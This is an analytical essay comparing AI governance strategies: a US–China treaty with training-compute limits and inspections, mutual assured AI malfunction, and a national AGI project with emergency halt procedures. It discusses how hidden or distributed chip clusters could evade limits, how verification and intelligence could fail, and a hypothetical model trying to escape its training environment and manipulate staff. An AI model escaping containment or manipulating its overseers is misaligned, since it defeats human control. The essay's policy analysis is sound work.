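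The draft agreement defines superintelligence as an AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could not safely test for that ability, so the agreement regulates the steps that might lead to such an AI and treats unauthorised work beyond its limits as an attempt to build one. The first limits apply to training.

| Amount of training | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
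| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer submits its code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve, and only listed techniques are allowed |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that existed before the agreement | Banned, apart from approved exceptions |

These limits are strict. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, three times the permitted maximum, and California's safety law applies only to models trained with more than a hundred times that maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model and better methods will make models of any given size more capable.

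The agreement also limits unmonitored hardware. It measures computing capacity in H100s, Nvidia chips that many developers use for AI. Any connected group of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Owners could keep their chips, and large data centres could stay where they are. Governments would update their registers at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre, and countries outside the agreement would normally be unable to buy them.

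Governments would also ban or supervise research on more powerful general-purpose AI, more efficient training, training spread across many small sites, and better AI chips. Research on particular uses of AI, such as drug discovery, could continue. To check compliance, officials would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the leading companies have only about 5,000 technical staff between them.

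An Executive Council, initially made up of just the United States and China, would run the agreement. A technical body would handle the details, and its director could immediately tighten the limits for up to 30 days. If inspectors found a violation, governments would begin with dispute resolution, diplomacy and sanctions. They could then escalate to disrupting the project, including by disabling its chips.

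The approval rule for inspections in the MIRI draft looks weak. A country has to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only after the council approves the inspection by consensus. With two members, either could veto an inspection of its own site. The draft models its inspections on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under the convention an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it. Each country would also keep its own intelligence effort under the MIRI draft, and a veto would look suspicious, but copying the convention's rule would be better.

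Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until researchers have a several-year record of solving safety problems and agree on how to make superintelligence safe, which could take decades.

### How long an unmonitored cluster would need

A limit on training is only as good as the limit on hidden hardware, because a small cluster can perform a large calculation if it runs for long enough. The time it needs is:

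time = training limit / (chips × operations per second × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's maximum speed that it achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50% utilisation and a low-precision number format, in which one H100 has a maximum speed of about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 16 chips would take 10²⁴ / (16 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5) seconds to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, which is about 63 million seconds, or two years.

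| Unmonitored H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | 32 years |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | 3 years |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | 117 days |

The owner of 16 chips could exceed the lower limit in about a week but would need much longer to exceed the upper one. The owner of 1,000 chips, costing about $31 million at 2025 prices, could exceed the upper limit in under two weeks. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of about 10,000 chips. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult to find. Mid-sized clusters are therefore the most worrying, because they are hard to find and still fast enough for their owners to break the rules.

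A cheater might also link 63 sites of 16 chips each. Slow connections between the sites would reduce utilisation, but even at 10% utilisation the chips would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 58 days. The agreement therefore forbids research on training across separate sites, as well as splitting up clusters to avoid the rules.

### Checking what declared chips are doing

Compute is practical to inspect because it is measurable and only a few companies have much of it, as the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out. However, it is an indirect measure of danger. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses limits on initial training because researchers do not yet understand AI safety well enough to base the rules directly on a safety case, which is a developer's argument that its system is safe.

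Once inspectors have located the chips, they need to know whether the chips are training a new model or running an existing one. Cameras and power meters give some evidence. Inspectors can also replace fast network cables with slow ones, because training by 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does. If no method is good enough, the MIRI draft requires the owner to switch the chips off while inspectors watch.

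*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that counting a model's total training may not be enough for an agreement between rivals. It proposes recording evidence that ties each calculation to a particular chip and time, then repeating some of the work on separate machines to check the records. The equipment is not ready. Wiping a rack's memory would stop a cheater from storing hidden work there, but in an initial test the process took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes unwiped.

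Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* is more optimistic that rivals will be able to prove claims such as "this compute is not training a model". Amodo develops hardware for this purpose, so it has a stake in that conclusion. Military systems will be harder to verify. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons. The MIRI draft would allow lighter physical checks at sensitive facilities, even though those are the places a rival would suspect.

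### Better algorithms and hidden chips

The compute needed to train a model to a given level of ability has fallen to about a third of the previous year's amount each year. At that rate, a training run that takes two years on 16 chips today would take nine days on the same chips in four years. A single discovery can also save as much compute as several ordinary improvements. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of normal progress.

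Scher and colleagues would restrict AI research, though they say this is normally a bad idea. They argue that without restrictions, governments would eventually have to monitor home computers. They base part of their case on American nuclear law, which makes some information secret from the moment someone creates it. The courts have never settled whether such secrecy is constitutional. Researchers can also carry ideas in their heads, so a ban is likely to slow progress rather than stop it.

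Plan A makes the research public. Companies can't profit from keeping a discovery secret, so they have less reason to race for one. Other governments can object if a discovery looks dangerous. In the scenario, regulators also steer companies towards larger training runs rather than better algorithms. But publication gives hidden projects access to the research too.

The rate of algorithmic progress matters because some chips will stay hidden. Suppose a country is one year from superintelligence if it uses all its compute, and it conceals 1.5% of that compute. If algorithms stopped improving, the hidden project would need about 67 years. If they became three times as efficient each year, it would need about four. This simple model ignores the compute that researchers need to discover better algorithms. Plan A estimates that a hidden project would need more than a decade, so the plan depends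 on slowing algorithmic progress substantially even while companies publish their methods.

A small percentage of a country's chips can also be a large number of chips. If a country had the equivalent of five million H100s (an invented figure), 1.5% would be 75,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under four hours and 10²⁶ in about 16 days. Scher and colleagues also argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips. Plan A answers that the open projects would stay well ahead of any hidden one, but this doesn't apply under a complete halt, when the hidden project may be the only one advancing.

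Inspectors could see signs of a hidden project without finding it. For example, chip sales might not match the register, a building might use far more electricity than its owner can explain, or several well-known researchers might stop publishing and move to the same town. Both plans also rely on employees who report violations, and the MIRI draft would require governments to offer them asylum.

Any agreement that regulates only training faces a newer problem. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could advance AI research much by themselves. A year later, Amodei wrote in his essay that AI improving AI "is starting to happen across the industry". If he is right, inspectors would also have to monitor what existing models do, which the MIRI researchers consider much harder to verify. They had warned that delay could weaken their plan in this way.

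### Concentrated power and lost benefits

A body that tracks every large computing cluster and follows researchers from job to job could become oppressive. In the MIRI draft, two governments would also decide what everyone else may build. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this danger but think continuing on the present course is worse, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest narrow powers, openness and joint control by several countries. These safeguards would be more convincing if the draft gave smaller countries a vote on the council from the start.

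Plan A spreads power more widely by letting every country see the research and use the models. It expects strong opposition from the leading AI companies because they stand to gain most from the race. But the plan ends with AIs controlling some of the most important powers of government. A mistake about whether those AIs are trustworthy could be permanent, and Plan A gives its biggest concern as a harmful design getting past all the safeguards.

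A halt would also delay medicines and other benefits. If more capable AI would save a million lives a year, delaying it by ten years would mean ten million deaths that it could have prevented. With eight billion people alive, the halt would save more lives than the delay lost if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.125 percentage points. But a halt that only postponed the same danger by ten years would delay the benefits without reducing the overall risk, so the case for a halt depends mainly on whether researchers would make progress on safety in the meantime.

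The MIRI draft reduces the loss by allowing existing models to keep running and by permitting exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Plan A goes much further, with a scenario in which economies more than double in some years and every person receives a dividend worth $25,000 a year in 2033. Those figures depend on speculative forecasts about AI and robots, so a government shouldn't count on them when it weighs the losses from a slowdown.

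### Reluctance in Washington and Beijing

Neither the United States nor China has announced any limit on training. On the day he signed the accord with the AI companies, Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The dialogue and incident channel that he and Xi Jinping agreed on do not limit development either. Plan A would require the two countries to manage the chip supply together, but Washington still restricts China's access to advanced chips.

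Scher and colleagues concede that the political will doesn't exist. They believe it would appear if leaders understood the risk, and they propose starting with easier steps such as openness about data centres. Plan A argues that China would accept because it is behind, so a tie would improve its position. The American lead also gives Washington a reason to refuse, and Scher and colleagues list losing it among the drawbacks of their own plan. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo suggests that the United States regulate its own companies first and then invite China to join. This would show good faith, but the rules would burden only American companies until China agreed.

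Both countries would also have to stay in the agreement after signing it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that monitoring can reveal a violation but can't give either country a reason to stay as technology, leaders and relative power change. He adds that the system would still require trust, since each side must rely on the other's declarations, the inspectors and the monitoring hardware. He is right on both points, and a government that expects to win the race may leave however good the inspections are. But the nuclear treaties lasted for decades between governments that did not trust each other. An AI agreement that lasted only ten years could still be worthwhile, provided the race afterwards was no worse than the one it interrupted.

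### What a halt within weeks would require

An emergency could change political opinion much faster than engineers can build monitoring devices, so governments that want the option of a rapid halt need to prepare the items below in advance. Preparation times without a named source are estimates.

| What must exist | What it is for | Time to prepare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A list of large data centres, with a night-time contact at each | Sending the order to the right people | Days or weeks for the largest |
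| A legal power to stop training | Making companies obey, with compensation where the law requires it | Months or years; the United States has no such law |
| Inspectors whom both countries have approved, with visas and equipment | Confirming that the other side has stopped | Months |
| Devices that distinguish training from running a model | Letting hospitals and businesses keep using existing AI | One to two years, according to Astral Codex Ten |
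| A draft agreement with limits, exceptions and conditions for restarting | Avoiding negotiations from scratch | Months or years |
| Secure storage for model weights | Preventing someone from stealing a halted model and continuing the work | Months or years |

Without the monitoring devices, governments would have to use cruder methods. They could order the owners of the largest training clusters to switch them off or change to slow network cables, then check the owners' declarations against electricity use and satellite images. Some customers would lose service for a while.

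Scher and colleagues suggest a phased version of their plan. Governments would declare and bring under control all data centres with more than 100,000 H100s in the first 10 days, and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. During those 40 days, a cluster just below the second threshold could perform about 3.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is 34 times the agreement's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP. An emergency halt therefore could not enforce that limit at first. Governments could start with a limit of about 10²⁶ FLOP and lower it as inspectors find smaller clusters.

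The United States and China could test much of how a training halt would work before any treaty exists. One data centre in each country could stop training for a day while observers from the other country watched the power meters. The observers would record how long they took to get inside, whether the readings matched the owner's account, and how many customers lost a service that was supposed to keep running.

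## Acting without an international agreement

Two strategies assume that rival governments would refuse a treaty or break it. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), each state threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to build superintelligence first. In a national project, a government takes direct control of its country's most advanced AI development, usually in the hope of finishing before its rivals.

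### The argument for mutual sabotage

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) introduced mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who ran the data company Scale AI at the time. MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear doctrine under which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it. Under MAIM, a state would threaten to act before its rival's project succeeds rather than to retaliate afterward.

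Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, restate the argument in reply to critics. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons faster than anyone could answer them, perhaps including a way round its rivals' nuclear forces.
2. The lead could open up quickly. Once AI does all the research on better AI, which they call "intelligence recursion", an advantage of a few months could become overwhelming.
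3. People would barely supervise such research, so the state might instead lose control of its AI, which would endanger its rivals and allies too.
4. Rivals can't rely on promises. Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance that the AI was for peaceful purposes.
5. Rivals can interfere. Advanced AI needs huge, hot data centres that are hard to put underground, and most developers have weak security.
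6. A state that expects interference will therefore hold back.

The threat would rise in steps, so that the other side has chances to back down.

| Step | Example | What could go wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Espionage | Learning what a project can do | The spies may steal the model as well |
| Covert sabotage | Spoiling a training run | The developer restores a saved version |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's power or cooling | The victim retaliates |
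| Physical attack | Bombing the data centre | Two nuclear powers are at war |
| Broader hostilities | Threatening targets unrelated to AI | The dispute is no longer limited to one project |

Hendrycks and colleagues think states would behave this way by default, but that this would be dangerous without some care. They want governments to explain the steps to one another, develop ways to disable AI projects, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also want inspections to help rivals distinguish a bid for superintelligence from an ordinary chatbot service.

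The paper also proposes that governments keep dangerous AI from terrorists and other rogue actors by tracking advanced chips, enforcing export controls and securing model weights. To stay competitive, governments would make more AI chips at home, secure their supply of drones and write laws for AI agents.

These measures can weaken deterrence. If American export controls put China further behind in AI, China has more reason to fear American superintelligence and less to lose from sabotaging American AI projects. Hendrycks and Khoja themselves suggest that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

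### Whether a rival could see the decisive moment

A state that relies on this threat has to know when to carry it out. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold doubts that it would know. Satellites and sales records can reveal chips and data centres, but little about new algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed much less infrastructure than its American competitors. Spying to measure a rival's progress also looks much like spying to steal its methods.

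As with a developer's monitors, most alarms about a rare event would be false. In an invented example, analysts watch 20 large foreign projects, one of which is a real bid for superintelligence. If they flag a real bid 80% of the time and a harmless project 10% of the time, about 70% of the projects they flag will be harmless. A state that feared domination might well attack on evidence this weak, because it would think missing the real bid was far worse than attacking a harmless project.

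Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. This is fair, since intelligence services would spy on AI projects and prepare cyberattacks even without MAIM, but it doesn't make an attack on a harmless project less likely. Hendrycks and Khoja also say that rivals would have time to react, because most projections allow months or years between the start of recursion and superintelligence, but nobody has been able to test those projections.

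### Whether the red lines are clear enough

A red line is an act that a state says it will answer with force. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay that gives its author's own views, tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence. Three concern the red line: nobody can reach the forbidden goal without crossing it, the threatening state can monitor it, and both sides understand it. The other four are that the threatening state is able to act, that it is willing to act, that the damage would outweigh what the target hopes to gain, and that the target takes such damage into account at all.

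Fully automated AI research, the red line Hendrycks prefers, does poorly on the first three. A company could automate a little more of its research each month without any one step obviously justifying an attack. Amodei's essay of September 2026 suggests this is already happening, but no government announced that anyone had crossed a line.

Inspections and the threat of sabotage also depend on each other. Hendrycks and colleagues expect a state to win the right to inspect its rival by threatening sabotage. But the state needs something like an inspection to tell whether the rival has crossed the line, so at first its threat is not very credible.

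Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. The United States has never said exactly which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and no country has taken the grid down. Governments could clarify their limits through regular talks, and if talks failed, a small act of sabotage would show that a project had gone too far. The comparison with the grid is only partly convincing, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas a company's engineers might disagree about whether their research was "fully automated".

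The MIRI essay proposes drawing the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres. These activities are easier to monitor, and an earlier line would leave much more time to react. But states would be threatening force over activities that are now entirely normal, and everyone would wait longer for the benefits of advanced AI.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project or provoke a war

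Sabotage may only slow a project down. Developers watch a training run closely and can return to the last good version if something spoils it. The MIRI essay points out that even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In tabletop exercises the essay's author has seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both kept developing AI, but more slowly.

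For example, suppose a project needs 24 months of work, and every six months an attack destroys the most recent two months of progress. The project would finish in month 34, ten months late. To stop it completely, each attack would have to destroy everything the team had done since the previous one. The delay might still be useful if governments used the time to negotiate or researchers used it to make AI safer.

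*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) that Hendrycks and Khoja quote, raises a different difficulty. A country loses its AI programme whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and is attacked, so it might as well carry on and hope. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat can target the riskiest methods, above all recursion, and so push a rival towards safer ones. A rival that persisted would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would reveal its intentions. This is a good answer if the rival can keep the rest of its programme, but it fails if leaders believe that recursion is the only way to win.

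More severe attacks are riskier for the attacker too. Wildeford and Delaney note in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. Physical attacks would be riskier still, because China's long-range missiles apparently give no sign of whether they carry a nuclear warhead, and American officers might mistake a strike on a data centre for the start of a nuclear war.

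Sabotage could also cause the loss of control it is meant to prevent. A cyberattack might disable the monitors around a dangerous model but leave the model running. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article argues that stealing a rival's weights is a form of sabotage because it narrows the rival's lead. The theft would also create a second copy of the model, held by people who had not built it and might know less about how to contain it.

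### What happens when development disperses

All this assumes that advanced AI depends on a few large, vulnerable sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen American developers of frontier models, some with several worksites. Wildeford and Delaney add that a determined state could train models across many locations or build underground.

Hendrycks and Khoja think such defences would take so much time and money that the builder would fall behind. That may be true for now. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling to a third each year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million in five years ($1 billion / 3⁵). Many groups could then afford one, and no air force could find them all. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM is temporary and hope it will hold for some years, until states can move to a system based on verification.

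Wildeford and Delaney also question whether superintelligence would bring dominance, which is the first step of the argument. They argue that AI might improve gradually enough for rivals to keep up, that rivals might steal the leading model, and that a country that protected its nuclear weapons could still deter an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that AI that develops better AI could turn even a small lead into a large one.

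Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* later quantified the dispute, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur.

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
| --- | --- |
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | 70% |
| If so, China's sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

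Multiplying the probabilities of the claims gives about 25%. Even if the first claim were certain, the result would rise only to 36%. These estimates are one person's judgements, and readers in the comments gave both higher and lower figures. Still, a planner who agrees with them should think MAIM is more likely to fail than to work.

Some researchers at RAND would rather make an attack less tempting. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want to make the AI industry resilient enough to survive one. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, combines resilience with mutual restraint and assurances. Resilience works against MAIM, which depends on each side's projects staying vulnerable. A government that wants MAIM to work might have to leave its best data centres less secure than it could make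 them, and few ministers would want to defend that decision after a theft.

### The security case for a national project

A government could instead try to protect its country's AI research by running the research itself. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended acquiring artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The leading American models still come from private companies.

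In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) conclude that China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. They work at Gladstone AI, an American firm, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including AI researchers, intelligence officers and former special-forces soldiers. One researcher said people at his company joked that it was the leading Chinese AI lab, because China was probably spying on everything it did.

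The hardware supply chain is also a weakness. American data centres contain Chinese components that could hide surveillance or sabotage equipment, and factories in Taiwan make most of the advanced chips. Replacing those suppliers would take years. Harris and Harris also worry about employees with family or financial ties to China, but a large share of the researchers are Chinese nationals, so excluding them would deprive a project of much of its talent.

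In one scenario for how a race might end, an American company comes close to superintelligence, and China steals what it needs, then sabotages the company while Chinese developers finish the work. In that case, racing ahead with poor security would help China. A former OpenAI researcher suggested that companies know this but fear falling behind if they spend more on security. He was guessing, but if he is right, only a government could make all of them spend more at once.

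Much of the evidence comes from unnamed people, and the published version has redactions, so outsiders can't check the strongest claims. The case for better security also doesn't show that the government should own the research. Harris and Harris list measures the United States could take without a full national project.

### How a project could stop itself

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes ways to make a national project safer, without taking a position on whether one is a good idea. Staff would report on a model at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever it showed any ability listed as dangerous. Urgent reports would go straight to the project's leaders and the president. Hastings-Woodhouse borrows this direct route from CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut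 the time for a warning to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

A stop might happen like this:

1. An engineer sees a model trying to break out of its training environment and calls a designated colleague, who halts the run. That colleague stays away from the model while on duty, in case it has learned to manipulate people.
2. Within an hour, the engineer justifies the halt to the project's auditors and risk analysts.
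3. If they find the threat credible, it goes to the project's board and a senior government official within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to resume. The technical team has to present a safety case, and more than a simple majority must accept it.

The president could also order a halt through the same colleague. Every halt would then depend on one person, so the project would need a deputy and frequent drills. Letting every engineer stop a run would also help a saboteur, but a false alarm would do little harm if the halt expired after an hour unless someone senior approved it.

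Staff with less urgent concerns could use a dissent channel. A panel from outside their chain of command would have to resolve the complaint, and a representative could argue it on their behalf to keep them anonymous.

Congress would give the board binding authority over safety decisions, including whether to train a larger model or let an existing one help with research. The board's members would be civilians with expertise in catastrophic AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests appointing them the way the United States appoints its nuclear safety board. The president nominates up to five members of that board, the Senate confirms them, and no party holds more than three seats.

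She concedes that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of 2025, and concludes that the project would probably have to pause. A government that had set up the project to beat China would find this very hard to accept. She therefore wants leaders to keep the option of giving up the race, and wants a separate team to develop verification methods that leaders could offer China if they gave it up.

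### Central control, concentrated power and a faster race

A single American project could apply one set of limits without the risk that a less careful American company would overtake it. That is an advantage over the present arrangement, in which Anthropic weakened its promise to pause because of its competitors. But foreign competitors would remain, and the project might prompt them to speed up.

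Hendrycks and colleagues oppose a "Manhattan Project", arguing that China would not wait for the United States to gain permanent superiority and that a project large enough to succeed would be easy to see and attack. Harris and Harris want the project to disrupt similar work by America's adversaries, which would raise the tension further. Such a project would give China the motive for sabotage that MAIM predicts.

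The danger at home is that whoever controls the project would control the most powerful technology in the world. Hastings-Woodhouse excludes this problem from her report. Harris and Harris want something like the nuclear chain of command, so that no person or group could use superintelligence unchecked. But an American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's consent. The nuclear procedures only confirm that an order is genuine, so similar procedures would do little to stop a president from using an AI against political opponents. A better rule would require the consent of people the president can't dismiss.

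### Who could stop development, and on what evidence

| | MAIM | National project with Hastings-Woodhouse's safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who could stop development | A rival state, by force, or the developer's own government under threat | An engineer briefly; the president or the board for longer |
| Evidence | Espionage, satellite images, chip purchases | Test results, the model's records, the team's safety case |
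| Who must make the case | Those who want to stop | The engineer for a first halt; after that, those who want to continue |
| Cost of a false alarm | Possibly a war | An hour or more of lost training |
| What it can't stop | A project nobody has found | Any project in another country |

The people inside a project have much better evidence than a foreign intelligence service, and they can act on it within minutes and with little loss. But they have less motive to stop the project, because their own government wants it to succeed. A rival government has a strong motive to stop it but may find out too late or attack the wrong building.

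A government could narrow this gap without a treaty by letting a rival's experts confirm that a pause had happened. The rival would then have less reason to attack, and the board's decision would be harder to reverse in secret. Delaney thinks research on verification and AI safety is worthwhile whether one prefers MAIM or an American race.

Each strategy has its own signs of failure. Deterrence is breaking down if a state responds to sabotage by moving its research underground and refusing to talk. A national project's safeguards have probably failed if the board has approved every new model, even those for which the technical team couldn't produce a safety case.
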